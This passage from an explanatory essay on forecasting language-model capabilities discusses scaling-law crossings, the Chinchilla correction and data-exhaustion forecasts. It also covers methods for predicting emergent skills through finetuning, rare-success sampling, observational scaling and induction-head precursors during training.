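x* = (a/b)^(1/(α−β))

The exponent 1/(α−β) magnifies any error in a/b, and it is very large when the two slopes are similar. The table shows the factor by which the crossing moves.

| Gap between exponents | 1% error in a/b | 5% error in a/b |
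|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.025 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 130 |

The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues' two curves are 0.025 apart, so a 5% error in the loss predicted by either curve moves their crossing sevenfold. For C petaflop-days of compute, their paper gives the tokens used by a compute-efficient run as 4×10^10·C^0.26 in the main text and as 2×10^10·C^0.27 in an appendix. The curves cross at 1.1×10^5 petaflop-days with the first formula and at 1.1×10^4 with the second, which matches the published figure. Rounding the exponent of the data-limit curve to 0.03 would move the second crossing to about 8.5×10^4.

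The uncertainty looks much smaller in calendar time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they cross the range from 10^3 to 10^5 petaflop-days in less than three years.

### How developers bypassed it

In early 2020 the paper described the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away", but developers reached its compute level, roughly 10^4 petaflop-days, in about two years. GPT-3 used a little over a third of that compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens, used almost exactly that much by the 6·N·D rule.

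At about the same time, Hoffmann and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the rule for dividing compute between model size and data was wrong. They trained over 400 models and found that the number of tokens should grow as about C^0.50, at the same rate as the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking updates during training) for runs of every length. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between bigger models and more data. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

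The correction almost removes the contradiction. If tokens grow as C^0.50, the data limit falls as C^(−0.0475), nearly as steeply as the compute law. If we keep the other constants from 2020 and take the 1.5 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for Gopher's compute, the crossing moves from 10^4 to about 10^38 petaflop-days. Another of their methods gives an exponent of 0.54 for the tokens, which leaves no crossing ahead. The figure of 10^38 isn't meaningful in itself, because it mixes constants from two sets of experiments, but it shows how much the forecast depended on one exponent. The joint formula for the loss from Hoffmann and colleagues, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, can't produce such a contradiction, because the loss of a finite model is always above E + B/D^β.

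The new rule has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly equal rates, although the best ratio between them depends on data quality. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter because α and β are nearly equal, so compute almost drops out of the formula. GPT-3 and PaLM had used fewer than two tokens per parameter. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), switching to the new rule is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and by 4 for one on the scale of PaLM.

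The bold conjecture was wrong, because performance kept improving in PaLM, which used about three times the compute of the crossing, and in later models that used far more. The modest forecast, that one of the laws would fail at or before the crossing, came true. But it deserves limited credit as a forecast of a break, because the rule for dividing compute had been wrong all along for runs with a suitable schedule. One of the three methods that exposed the error used no run above 3×10^21 FLOP, and the crossing was at nearly 300 times that compute.

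The predicted break is probably best described as bypassed. Developers soon moved to much more data per parameter, so nobody knows where the loss would have bent under the old rule, and one model near such an uncertain crossing can't settle it. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed slight curvature in their own results at high compute, so the new laws may not be perfectly straight either. The contradiction was still useful in 2020 as a sign that one of the fits might already be wrong, which researchers could check with small models.

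### When will the text run out?

Forecasts of data exhaustion combine a rising trend with a nearly fixed limit. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of public text written by people, and predicted that developers would have used all the high-quality text by 2024. A revision (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

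The revised estimate starts from Google's index, taken to be about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At around four bytes per token, and with the uncertainties combined, this gives roughly 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). The estimate assumes that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on the same text several times is worth having three to five times as much data. The resulting effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens in the paper, or 300 trillion in the same researchers' summary of it.

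On the demand side, the largest datasets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, datasets would reach the whole stock of 400 trillion tokens in 4.2 years, in 2028. The forecast combines this trend with a projection based on compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run with compute C uses √(20·C/6) tokens, so it would need the whole stock at about 5×10^28 FLOP.

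This crossing is much easier to place than the one between the loss curves, because demand rises steeply and the limit hardly moves. Doubling the stock delays the date by only about ten months. The date moved by four years because the first estimate of the stock was far too low. Villalobos and colleagues had counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, assuming that good data needed a large share of books, papers and other curated text. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. It rose by another factor of two to five when researchers found that models can reread text without much harm. Together these changes delay the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years. By 2024 Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the whole high-quality stock in the first estimate.

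The date also depends on how much developers overtrain their models. An overtrained model is smaller than the compute-optimal one and is trained on more text, and its smaller size makes it cheaper to run. If developers use five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the text runs out earlier, in 2027, and the training compute at that point falls to about 6×10^27 FLOP. At a hundred times the optimal number, the text would have run out in 2025. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used about ten times the optimal number.

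At the end of 2026, the revised forecast is still plausible, and its interval has begun. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, used around 5×10^25 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs has since grown fivefold a year, the largest runs of 2026 used about 6×10^27 FLOP. That is an eighth of the compute needed to exhaust the stock of human text with compute-optimal training, but about enough to exhaust it with fivefold overtraining. The comparison is rough because developers don't spend all of this compute on training on human text.

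Good text also seems to be getting scarcer. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies are buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so counting new pages now overstates the growth of human text. The limit may also come earlier in some languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) gives the Chinese share of web content as 1.3%. That share of the 510 trillion tokens above is under 7 trillion, less than half of what Llama 3 used.

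None of this shows that anyone has used up the stock, since companies would buy good books even if plenty of web text remained. The forecast is also hard to score, because the developers of some of the largest models don't publish the size of their datasets.

### Which trend gives way

A crossing gives no hint of which trend will change, or of what will replace it. Henighan and colleagues met this problem in 2020, when they found the same contradiction in models of small images. They pointed out that straight lines with different slopes always meet somewhere, and that the compute law, the data law or the rule for optimal model size had to fail by then. Changing the exponent for model size by 5% was enough to move the crossing a long way. (Data get whatever compute is left over, so a 5% change in that exponent, from 0.74, changes the one for data by about 14%.)

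They suggested that the compute curve would bend to follow the data curve near the crossing. Larger models learn more from each token on first reading, and their learning curves were getting closer to the data limit, so a model near the crossing would learn nearly everything it could from the text in one pass. This hypothesis was sensible, and they added that the best balance between model size and data might eventually change. But for language, that balance turned out to need correcting long before the crossing.

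Developers have even more ways around a shortage of text. They could add private messages and closed social-media platforms, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half, but privacy law and rival owners are obstacles. Models can also generate training data, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but less reliably elsewhere. Future training methods may also need less data. Villalobos and colleagues expected some combination of these to succeed, so they did not treat the exhaustion date as the date when progress would stop.

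If all of these failed, the loss curve still wouldn't have to break sharply when the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed dataset. Under compute-optimal training with α and β about equal, the parameter and data terms in the loss are also about equal, so even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of the reducible loss. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this gain equals that from up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. The curve would flatten gradually as developers used up the gain, and a forecaster might see very little change in the year the text ran out.

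## Predicting a skill that current models do not yet show

While every existing model scores at chance on a task, forecasters can't use those scores to estimate the threshold E, the loss at which improvement will start. They need another measurement that is related to the missing skill and already varies among existing models. Researchers have tried a model's score after extra training on the task, its success rate over a huge number of attempts, and its scores on other tests. Only the extra-training method has predicted a bend in ordinary scores from models that were nearly all at chance, and it has done so at most about a fourfold increase in compute ahead.

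### Finetuning weak models

Finetuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that it moves the point of emergence. They tested many checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, on tasks including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. As pretraining loss fell, the finetuned models' scores still stayed flat at first and then rose. But the rise began at a higher loss than without finetuning, that is, in weaker models, and more finetuning examples raised that loss further. Scores began to rise at about the same loss for checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

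A forecaster can therefore see the bend in weak models after finetuning, and watch it retreat towards stronger models as the number of examples shrinks. The method has three steps:

1. Finetune several checkpoints of a weak model on random subsets of the task data, from the full set down to a few hundred examples, and test each one.
2. Fit score = A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B to all the results together. This is the earlier formula with a threshold that depends on D, the number of finetuning examples: E(D) = k·log(D)^α + C. The fit gives more weight to results from small subsets.
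3. Set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt, which is five for MMLU. E(D) is then the forecast of the loss at which models will start to improve without finetuning.

Most of the risk is in the third step, because it extrapolates from hundreds of examples to about five. In the made-up case below, two curves of the required form agree to within 0.02 nats wherever there are data. Curve 1 is 1.80 + 0.01·(ln D)² and curve 2 is 1.29 + 0.146·ln D.

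| Finetuning examples | Bend on curve 1 | Bend on curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| 250 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 5 (the forecast) | 1.83 | 1.52 |

The two forecasts differ by 0.3 nats, which is more than the 0.25 nats between Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Results from 50 examples would separate the curves by 0.09 nats, but with so few examples the bend may lie beyond the best available checkpoint and so could not be observed. This is a problem on some tasks. When Snell and colleagues left out the three smallest amounts of data, the error grew from 0.003 to 0.99 nats on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and from 0.06 to 1.5 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), but it did not grow on MMLU or GSM8K.

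There is also no theoretical reason to expect five examples in a prompt to be equivalent to finetuning on five examples. Changing the number of examples in the prompt barely moved the bend on MMLU, while even very restricted changes to the model's weights moved it about as far as full finetuning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. The only support for the third step is that it gave good forecasts.

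### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted it to six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored at or near chance without finetuning. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to locate the true bend, and counted a forecast as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of it. The table gives the forecasts from all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and the longest lead at which a forecast from fewer checkpoints still succeeded.

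| Test | Forecast loss | True loss | 90% interval | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9× |

All four forecasts succeeded, with errors well below the limit, but the limit is generous. LLaMA 2 models with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters differ by 0.1 nats, so a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2.6 in model size and still count as a success. Snell and colleagues compared their formula with variants of itself, but not with a naive rule such as "the bend lies just beyond the best checkpoint". Such a rule might do quite well on tasks where that was true, so it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the method.

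The intervals did worse than the central forecasts. They contained the true bend on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but missed it on MMLU and CoLA. With correct 90% intervals, two or more misses in four would happen about 5% of the time. Intervals calculated a second way, by refitting to random resamples of the data, missed the bend on the same two tasks.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a 4.3-fold lead amounts to about 11 months and a 1.9-fold lead to about 5 months. Snell and colleagues contrast these leads with the 1,000-fold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on skills that smaller models already had.

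Even these leads are somewhat fragile. The figure for GSM8K comes from a fit that leaves out the last four checkpoints, but leaving out only the last three gives an error of 0.11 nats, just over the limit. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out a single checkpoint raised the error to almost 1 nat. Snell and colleagues also drew two random subsets of each size to reduce noise. Using only one of the two gave an error of 0.04 or 1.6 nats, depending on which one was used.

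A forecaster would probably notice an error as large as a nat, because it would put the bend for CommonsenseQA either at a loss of about 2.8, which the checkpoints had long passed while still scoring at chance, or at 0.8, far below the loss of any of these models. Smaller errors are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. With one of the two sets of subsets, the MMLU forecast was wrong by 0.24 nats, and nearly all of its 90% interval was at least 0.22 nats from the truth, so the interval would not have revealed the error.

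Larger models were also known to improve on all four benchmarks, so the experiment could not have produced a false alarm. Many tests of forecasting methods have the same weakness.

### A forecast that nobody could score

Snell and colleagues also made one forecast without knowing the answer. APPS is a collection of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04% of them, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The researchers finetuned all three models on parts of the APPS training set and found the same pattern as before. From the fit, they estimated that the bend would come at a loss of 1.36, below the largest model's loss of 1.50.

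To convert this into a model size, they fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, all trained on 2 trillion tokens. The fit gave about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 billion to 500 billion. Resampling the data gave a wider range, 225 billion to 830 billion. Training a model with 325 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens would take 4.6 times the compute of the largest of the four, a slightly longer lead than the method had achieved in any test.

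Those ranges cover uncertainty about the threshold but not about the conversion from loss to parameter count. Snell and colleagues read the four losses off a published chart as 1.75, 1.675, 1.575 and 1.50. A power law with no floor fits all four to within 0.005 nats, and so does one with a floor of 1 nat. The curve with no floor reaches a loss of 1.36 at about 300 billion parameters, while the curve with a floor reaches it at about 465 billion. Uncertainty about the floor therefore affects this forecast too, even if the threshold is exactly right.

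The forecast applied only if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, but Meta changed the recipe. It trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for LLaMA 2. In data collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 38% of HumanEval, an easier programming test, while the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 30% despite using more compute. Llama 3.1 later included a model with 405 billion parameters, inside the predicted range, but its APPS score could not test a forecast about the older recipe. Forecasts that assume a fixed recipe often go untested in this way, because developers rarely repeat an old recipe at several times the cost once they have a better one.

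### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Stating the APPS forecast in terms of loss alone, whatever the recipe, may not rescue it. Snell and colleagues and Du and colleagues both found that loss works well as a common scale within one recipe, but it is less reliable between recipes, even when the forecaster measures both losses on the same text. The second version of OpenLLaMA had different training data and a different tokenizer from the first. On a shared set of web text, the first version began to improve on MMLU at a loss of 2.23 and the second at 2.32. Snell and colleagues predicted 2.25 and 2.31, so they correctly forecast which data would produce the skill earlier, which could be a useful application of the method. But the 0.09-nat gap between the two observed thresholds nearly equals their whole margin for success, so a threshold taken from one recipe could easily fail for another.

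Developers also increasingly train models with the evaluation tasks in mind, for instance by including similarly formatted questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) adjusted for this by finetuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing it. After the adjustment, most of the apparent emergence disappeared, MMLU scores began to rise in much smaller models, and old and new models followed the same scaling law. This is consistent with the effect Snell and colleagues found. It also suggests that in practice their forecasts will tend to place emergence too late, because a model whose developers have prepared it for a task is already partly finetuned.

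The relationship between loss and task performance is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Chance also causes forecasting errors, even within a single recipe. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a skill can appear at quite different points in training depending on a model's random starting values. Runs that differ only in these values usually have very similar losses at the same step, so the skill presumably appears at different losses too. Snell and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, so they could not measure this variation. This variation gives forecasters a reason to look for precursors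 in the specific run they want to predict, as *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does with small models.

### Counting very rare successes

LLaMA 2 scored only 0.16% on APPS, but a model can't guess a correct program the way it can guess among four options. For tasks like this, a forecaster can skip the finetuning and measure the tiny success rate directly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with a method they called PassUntil, described in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each question, they sampled answers until r were correct and estimated the success rate as r/K, where K was the total number of answers sampled. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after a very large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

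As with GPT-3's three-digit addition, they took minus the logarithm of the success rate P to follow a power law in the number of parameters N:

P = exp(−c·N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log P) = log c − α·log N, a straight line that a forecaster can extend to larger models.

The estimator overstates success rates, especially for weak models. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts. With r = 1, the average estimate over many repetitions is about 9 in 10,000, because an early lucky success raises the average far more than a long wait lowers it. The estimate is too high by a larger factor when the true rate is lower, so the smallest models look too good and improvement with size looks too slow. Setting r to at least 2 and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) would remove this bias, apart from the effect of giving up early.

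Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the law to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the largest, using either one curve for the whole test or a separate curve for each question. With separate curves, they also used the loss on reference answers to help with questions that the small models almost never got right. The table gives the errors as percentages of the actual rate.

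| Test | Actual rate | Error, one curve | Error, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The paper's abstract gives the 0.05% figure, but the other three results are a better guide to what a forecaster should expect. The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and, because data grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times the compute. Emoji Movie (naming a film from a row of emojis) is a standard example of an emergent ability, yet the largest model still solved only 0.26% of it. The experiment showed that tiny success rates grow predictably over a small increase in scale, but no model reached the steep part of the curve on that task.

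On some tasks the line is not straight. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, log(−log P) fell faster and faster as models grew, so extending a straight line from small models would have overestimated the model size needed for success. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The usual explanation for sudden improvement, that a task needs many steps, does not account for the acceleration. If each step follows the law, the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest one later limits success, so the line flattens. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the task, and that one with a negligible effect in small models improves faster than the others and eventually dominates. A curve based on this idea fitted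 the results well, but they did not use it to predict anything in advance. While a mechanism is still negligible, it leaves almost no trace in the success rate, much as a sharp break leaves almost no trace in the loss.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) extrapolated considerably further in a later test, reported in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from GSM8K. They fitted a power law with a floor to minus the logarithm of the success rate, then backtested it by predicting the largest model's success rate from models trained with less compute. The predictions became reliable once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With one attempt per problem, the error then settled at around 10% of the logarithm. If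 the true rate is 1%, that means predicting between 0.6% and 1.6%.

A factor of 100 is far more than the finetuning method has achieved, although here the small models already succeeded occasionally. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting success from the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. The fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit used models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the predictions were no better overall. A forecaster would also have to extrapolate this probability for a model that does not exist yet.

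In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of measurement to forecast a single model's rare behaviour. They measured small probabilities on a limited set of queries and used them to make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries.

Sampling does not work on tests where guessing scores points, such as the four-option MMLU, because lucky guesses hide any tiny improvement. Where both methods apply, as on APPS, a forecaster could use each to check the other. If the finetuning forecast put the bend at 325 billion parameters and the forecast from the growth in rare successes put it at 2 trillion, at least one would be wrong, and the forecaster would know this before anyone trained the larger model.

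### Predicting one skill from others

Ruan and colleagues avoided training altogether by using models that other people had already released. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then found a few weighted sums of these scores that captured most of the differences between models. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone, roughly a measure of general ability, for nearly 80%. To predict a new task, they fitted

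log(p/(1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where p is the score on the task, S₁ to S₃ are the three sums, and the other letters are constants to fit.

Within one family, the sums rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so Ruan and colleagues could express any model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For unscrambling words, their formula is 2.00·log₁₀(C) − 6.11, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP. This corresponds to a score of 9% at the compute of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 44% at ten times that compute and 85% at a hundred times. With only a few models from one family, such a curve can easily look like a jump.

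They fitted the formula to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the other 30. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, the formula predicted much better than a fit to compute alone, which ignores how efficiently each family uses its compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the original 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since then, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions for the four tasks held up well, but those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off.

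Publishing the formulas in advance makes this better evidence than most backtests, but it supports a narrower claim than the ability to forecast unseen skills. Some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, and without them the fit could not have located the rise. On Persian question answering, where very few of the weaker models scored above chance, the prediction intervals could become wide. The September test also used the new models' actual scores on the standard tests. It showed that those scores predict performance on other tasks, even across recipes, but a forecaster would first have to predict the scores of a model that has not been trained yet.

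The weights can also be odd. The formula for three-digit subtraction gives by far the largest weight to XWinograd, a test of language understanding in several languages. A rise of three percentage points on that test lifts the predicted subtraction score from 50% to 74%. This may reflect a real correlation among the models of early 2024, but there is no obvious reason for it to last. The method also fits less well when the standard tests don't cover the skill being predicted, as Ruan and colleagues suspect happened with a task on phonetic spelling.

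*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related approach that uses proxy tasks, simpler tests whose results correlate with a skill that appears later. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is another extension, and it adds the missing forecast of general ability. The researchers backtested six methods on 38 models and chose one that predicts a model's rating in human comparisons from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. For the start of 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, of 87% for the best agents and 54% for agents with little task-specific engineering. Agents could already solve some of these problems, so the forecast extended a curve that was already rising. It also left out the gains from letting models think for longer.

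### When the task has no data

These methods have mostly worked on tasks with plenty of questions and known answers, and the skills people most want to forecast often have neither. Finetuning took hundreds of examples even at the low end. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues had to train on the test questions and evaluate on the validation set. A skill like running a long research project may have only a few good examples, and each might take an expert weeks to write. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as the work of an autonomous agent does.

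Sampling needs no training examples, but it needs a quick and reliable way to check each answer. It also becomes expensive for long tasks. At a dollar per attempt, 100,000 attempts at a single question cost $100,000. Prediction from other skills is much cheaper, but it needs a test of the target skill and at least a few models that do better than chance on it.

A forecaster who worries about misuse may not need the last step of the finetuning method, which extrapolates to five examples. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable examples can finetune the model too, so the threshold that matters for safety is the loss at which a finetuned model succeeds. Models reach that threshold earlier than the one for an ordinary prompt. Where suitable examples exist, the forecaster can often measure the finetuned threshold on current models.

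## Watching for precursors during a training run

A developer can also look inside a model during training for signs of a coming skill. The horizontal axis is then training steps (updates of the model's weights), and the forecast is for one particular run. The sign is usually a precursor, a piece of internal machinery that the skill needs and that forms first. This method has given accurate forecasts for one skill, continuing a repeated sequence, with a lead of about a sixth of the steps needed to learn it. It is much less clear whether the method would work for a skill whose machinery nobody has identified.

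### How a model learns to continue a repetition

A transformer contains many attention heads. For each token in a text, a head picks out certain tokens and copies information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads that work together to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a story introduces a character as Ada Quill, and "Ada" appears again a page later (each name being one token).

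1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, has given every token a record of the token before it. "Quill" therefore carries the information that it followed "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that carries this record, and finds "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict it as the next token.

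An induction head works even on random tokens, because the model has learned a rule and not a list of names. It takes two layers, since the induction head uses information written by another head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models never formed induction heads.

Induction heads form suddenly. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed, this improvement shifted too. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) attributes the abruptness to the interaction of three smaller circuits. One of the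 parts, the previous-token head, tends to form early, so its appearance can serve as a warning that induction heads may follow.

### Thirty runs that differ only by chance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which passages recur at varying distances. Howe counted the skill as present once a model's advantage on repeated random text reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm was triggered when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10, meaning it gave about a tenth of its attention to the token before.

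Runs with earlier alarms acquired the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the same order). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the skill, with a range of 825 to 1,125. A forecaster who knew only the settings would need an interval 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 events, while one who waited for the alarm would need only 300. Howe set the interval's width using 15 of the runs, and the interval then contained the event in all of the other 15.

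A high rank correlation doesn't by itself show that a method can forecast. Howe also tried an alarm that fires when the training loss falls below a fixed value, and chose the best value with hindsight. This rule ranked the runs equally well, again with a correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps and at worst it fired 25 steps after the event, so it was detecting the skill's arrival rather than predicting it. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equal, and now recommends always reporting ranking and lead together. The models' behaviour gave no useful warning of when the skill would arrive. They got slightly better at copying before the jump, but the timing of that improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump (correlation −0.03).

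### Blocked runs and a trap

All 30 models learned the skill, so those runs, like Snell and colleagues' finetuning tests, could not have produced a false alarm. Howe therefore trained 15 more models that could not learn the skill, and none of them set off the alarm. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, so they had nothing to learn induction from, and the other five had only one layer.

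The previous-token head did not form in the ten runs without repetition, because each token in that language depends only on the one just before it. The model needs only the current token to predict the next one, so a head that looks one step further back would not help. Howe had expected the head to form anyway and cause false alarms in these runs.

So Howe designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which the next token depends on the last two. A previous-token head is useful in this language whether or not anything repeats. The alarm fired in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, but the models never learned the skill. An induction circuit still needs a previous-token head, but here the head had formed for another reason. Attending to the previous token also helps predict real text, so the simple alarm would be risky to use on a real language model.

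The solution was to require both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying in the same test. The copying signal was also unreliable alone, since it briefly gave a false alarm in two of the ten trap-language runs that learned the skill. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. They also ranked the ten successful trap-language runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe chose this combined rule before training the models, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been found afterwards.

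Howe's experiments on grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones, gave other reasons for caution. A forecaster tuned to avoid false alarms had a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but it failed when Howe intervened on the size of the model's weights. The intervention disturbed the same features that had suppressed false alarms. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a planned check showed that it was mostly detecting Howe's interventions.

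### From a fixed lead to a proportional one

Howe froze the forecasting rule and then tested it on settings it had never been used on. The first row of the table gives the earlier check for comparison.

| What changed | Forecast for the event | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | About 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
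| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last row uses a different rule because Howe had meanwhile found that the lead could change with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size, the number of sequences per update, made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would make a typical lead over 2,200 steps, far outside an interval that ends at 1,125. The frozen rule had passed its first two tests because the changes made in those tests happened not to affect the speed of learning much.

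The alarm came at a roughly constant proportion of the steps needed to reach the skill. Across 80 runs, the median was 84%, with a range of 74% to 90%, so the model reaches the skill at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Measuring the lead in tokens would not have made it constant. If the lead were a fixed number of tokens, halving the batch size would double it in steps, but changing the learning rate would have no effect. Nobody has explained why the proportion is roughly constant. Howe's hypothesis is that several things the model could learn compete for the same updates, which would stretch the whole process in proportion.

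The proportional rule gives much wider intervals. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule gives an interval of 300 steps, while the proportional rule gives one from about step 6,100 to 7,500. That is nearly as wide as the whole spread of events in the original 30 runs, so predicting five out of five events correctly is a fairly easy test. The actual ratios in those five runs were between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval might also have contained all five events.

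### Forecasts for real language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict the timing before training even starts. Their formula is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, B the batch size in sequences and C the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

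A correlation that high still allows sizeable errors when the data cover such a wide range of settings. The developers of the Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe found that induction was still absent in Pythia models at 1.07 billion. The formula also gives the same answer for every seed. This adds little error if seeds hardly matter, and the three seeds that Aoyama and colleagues tried in each of six settings gave similar results.

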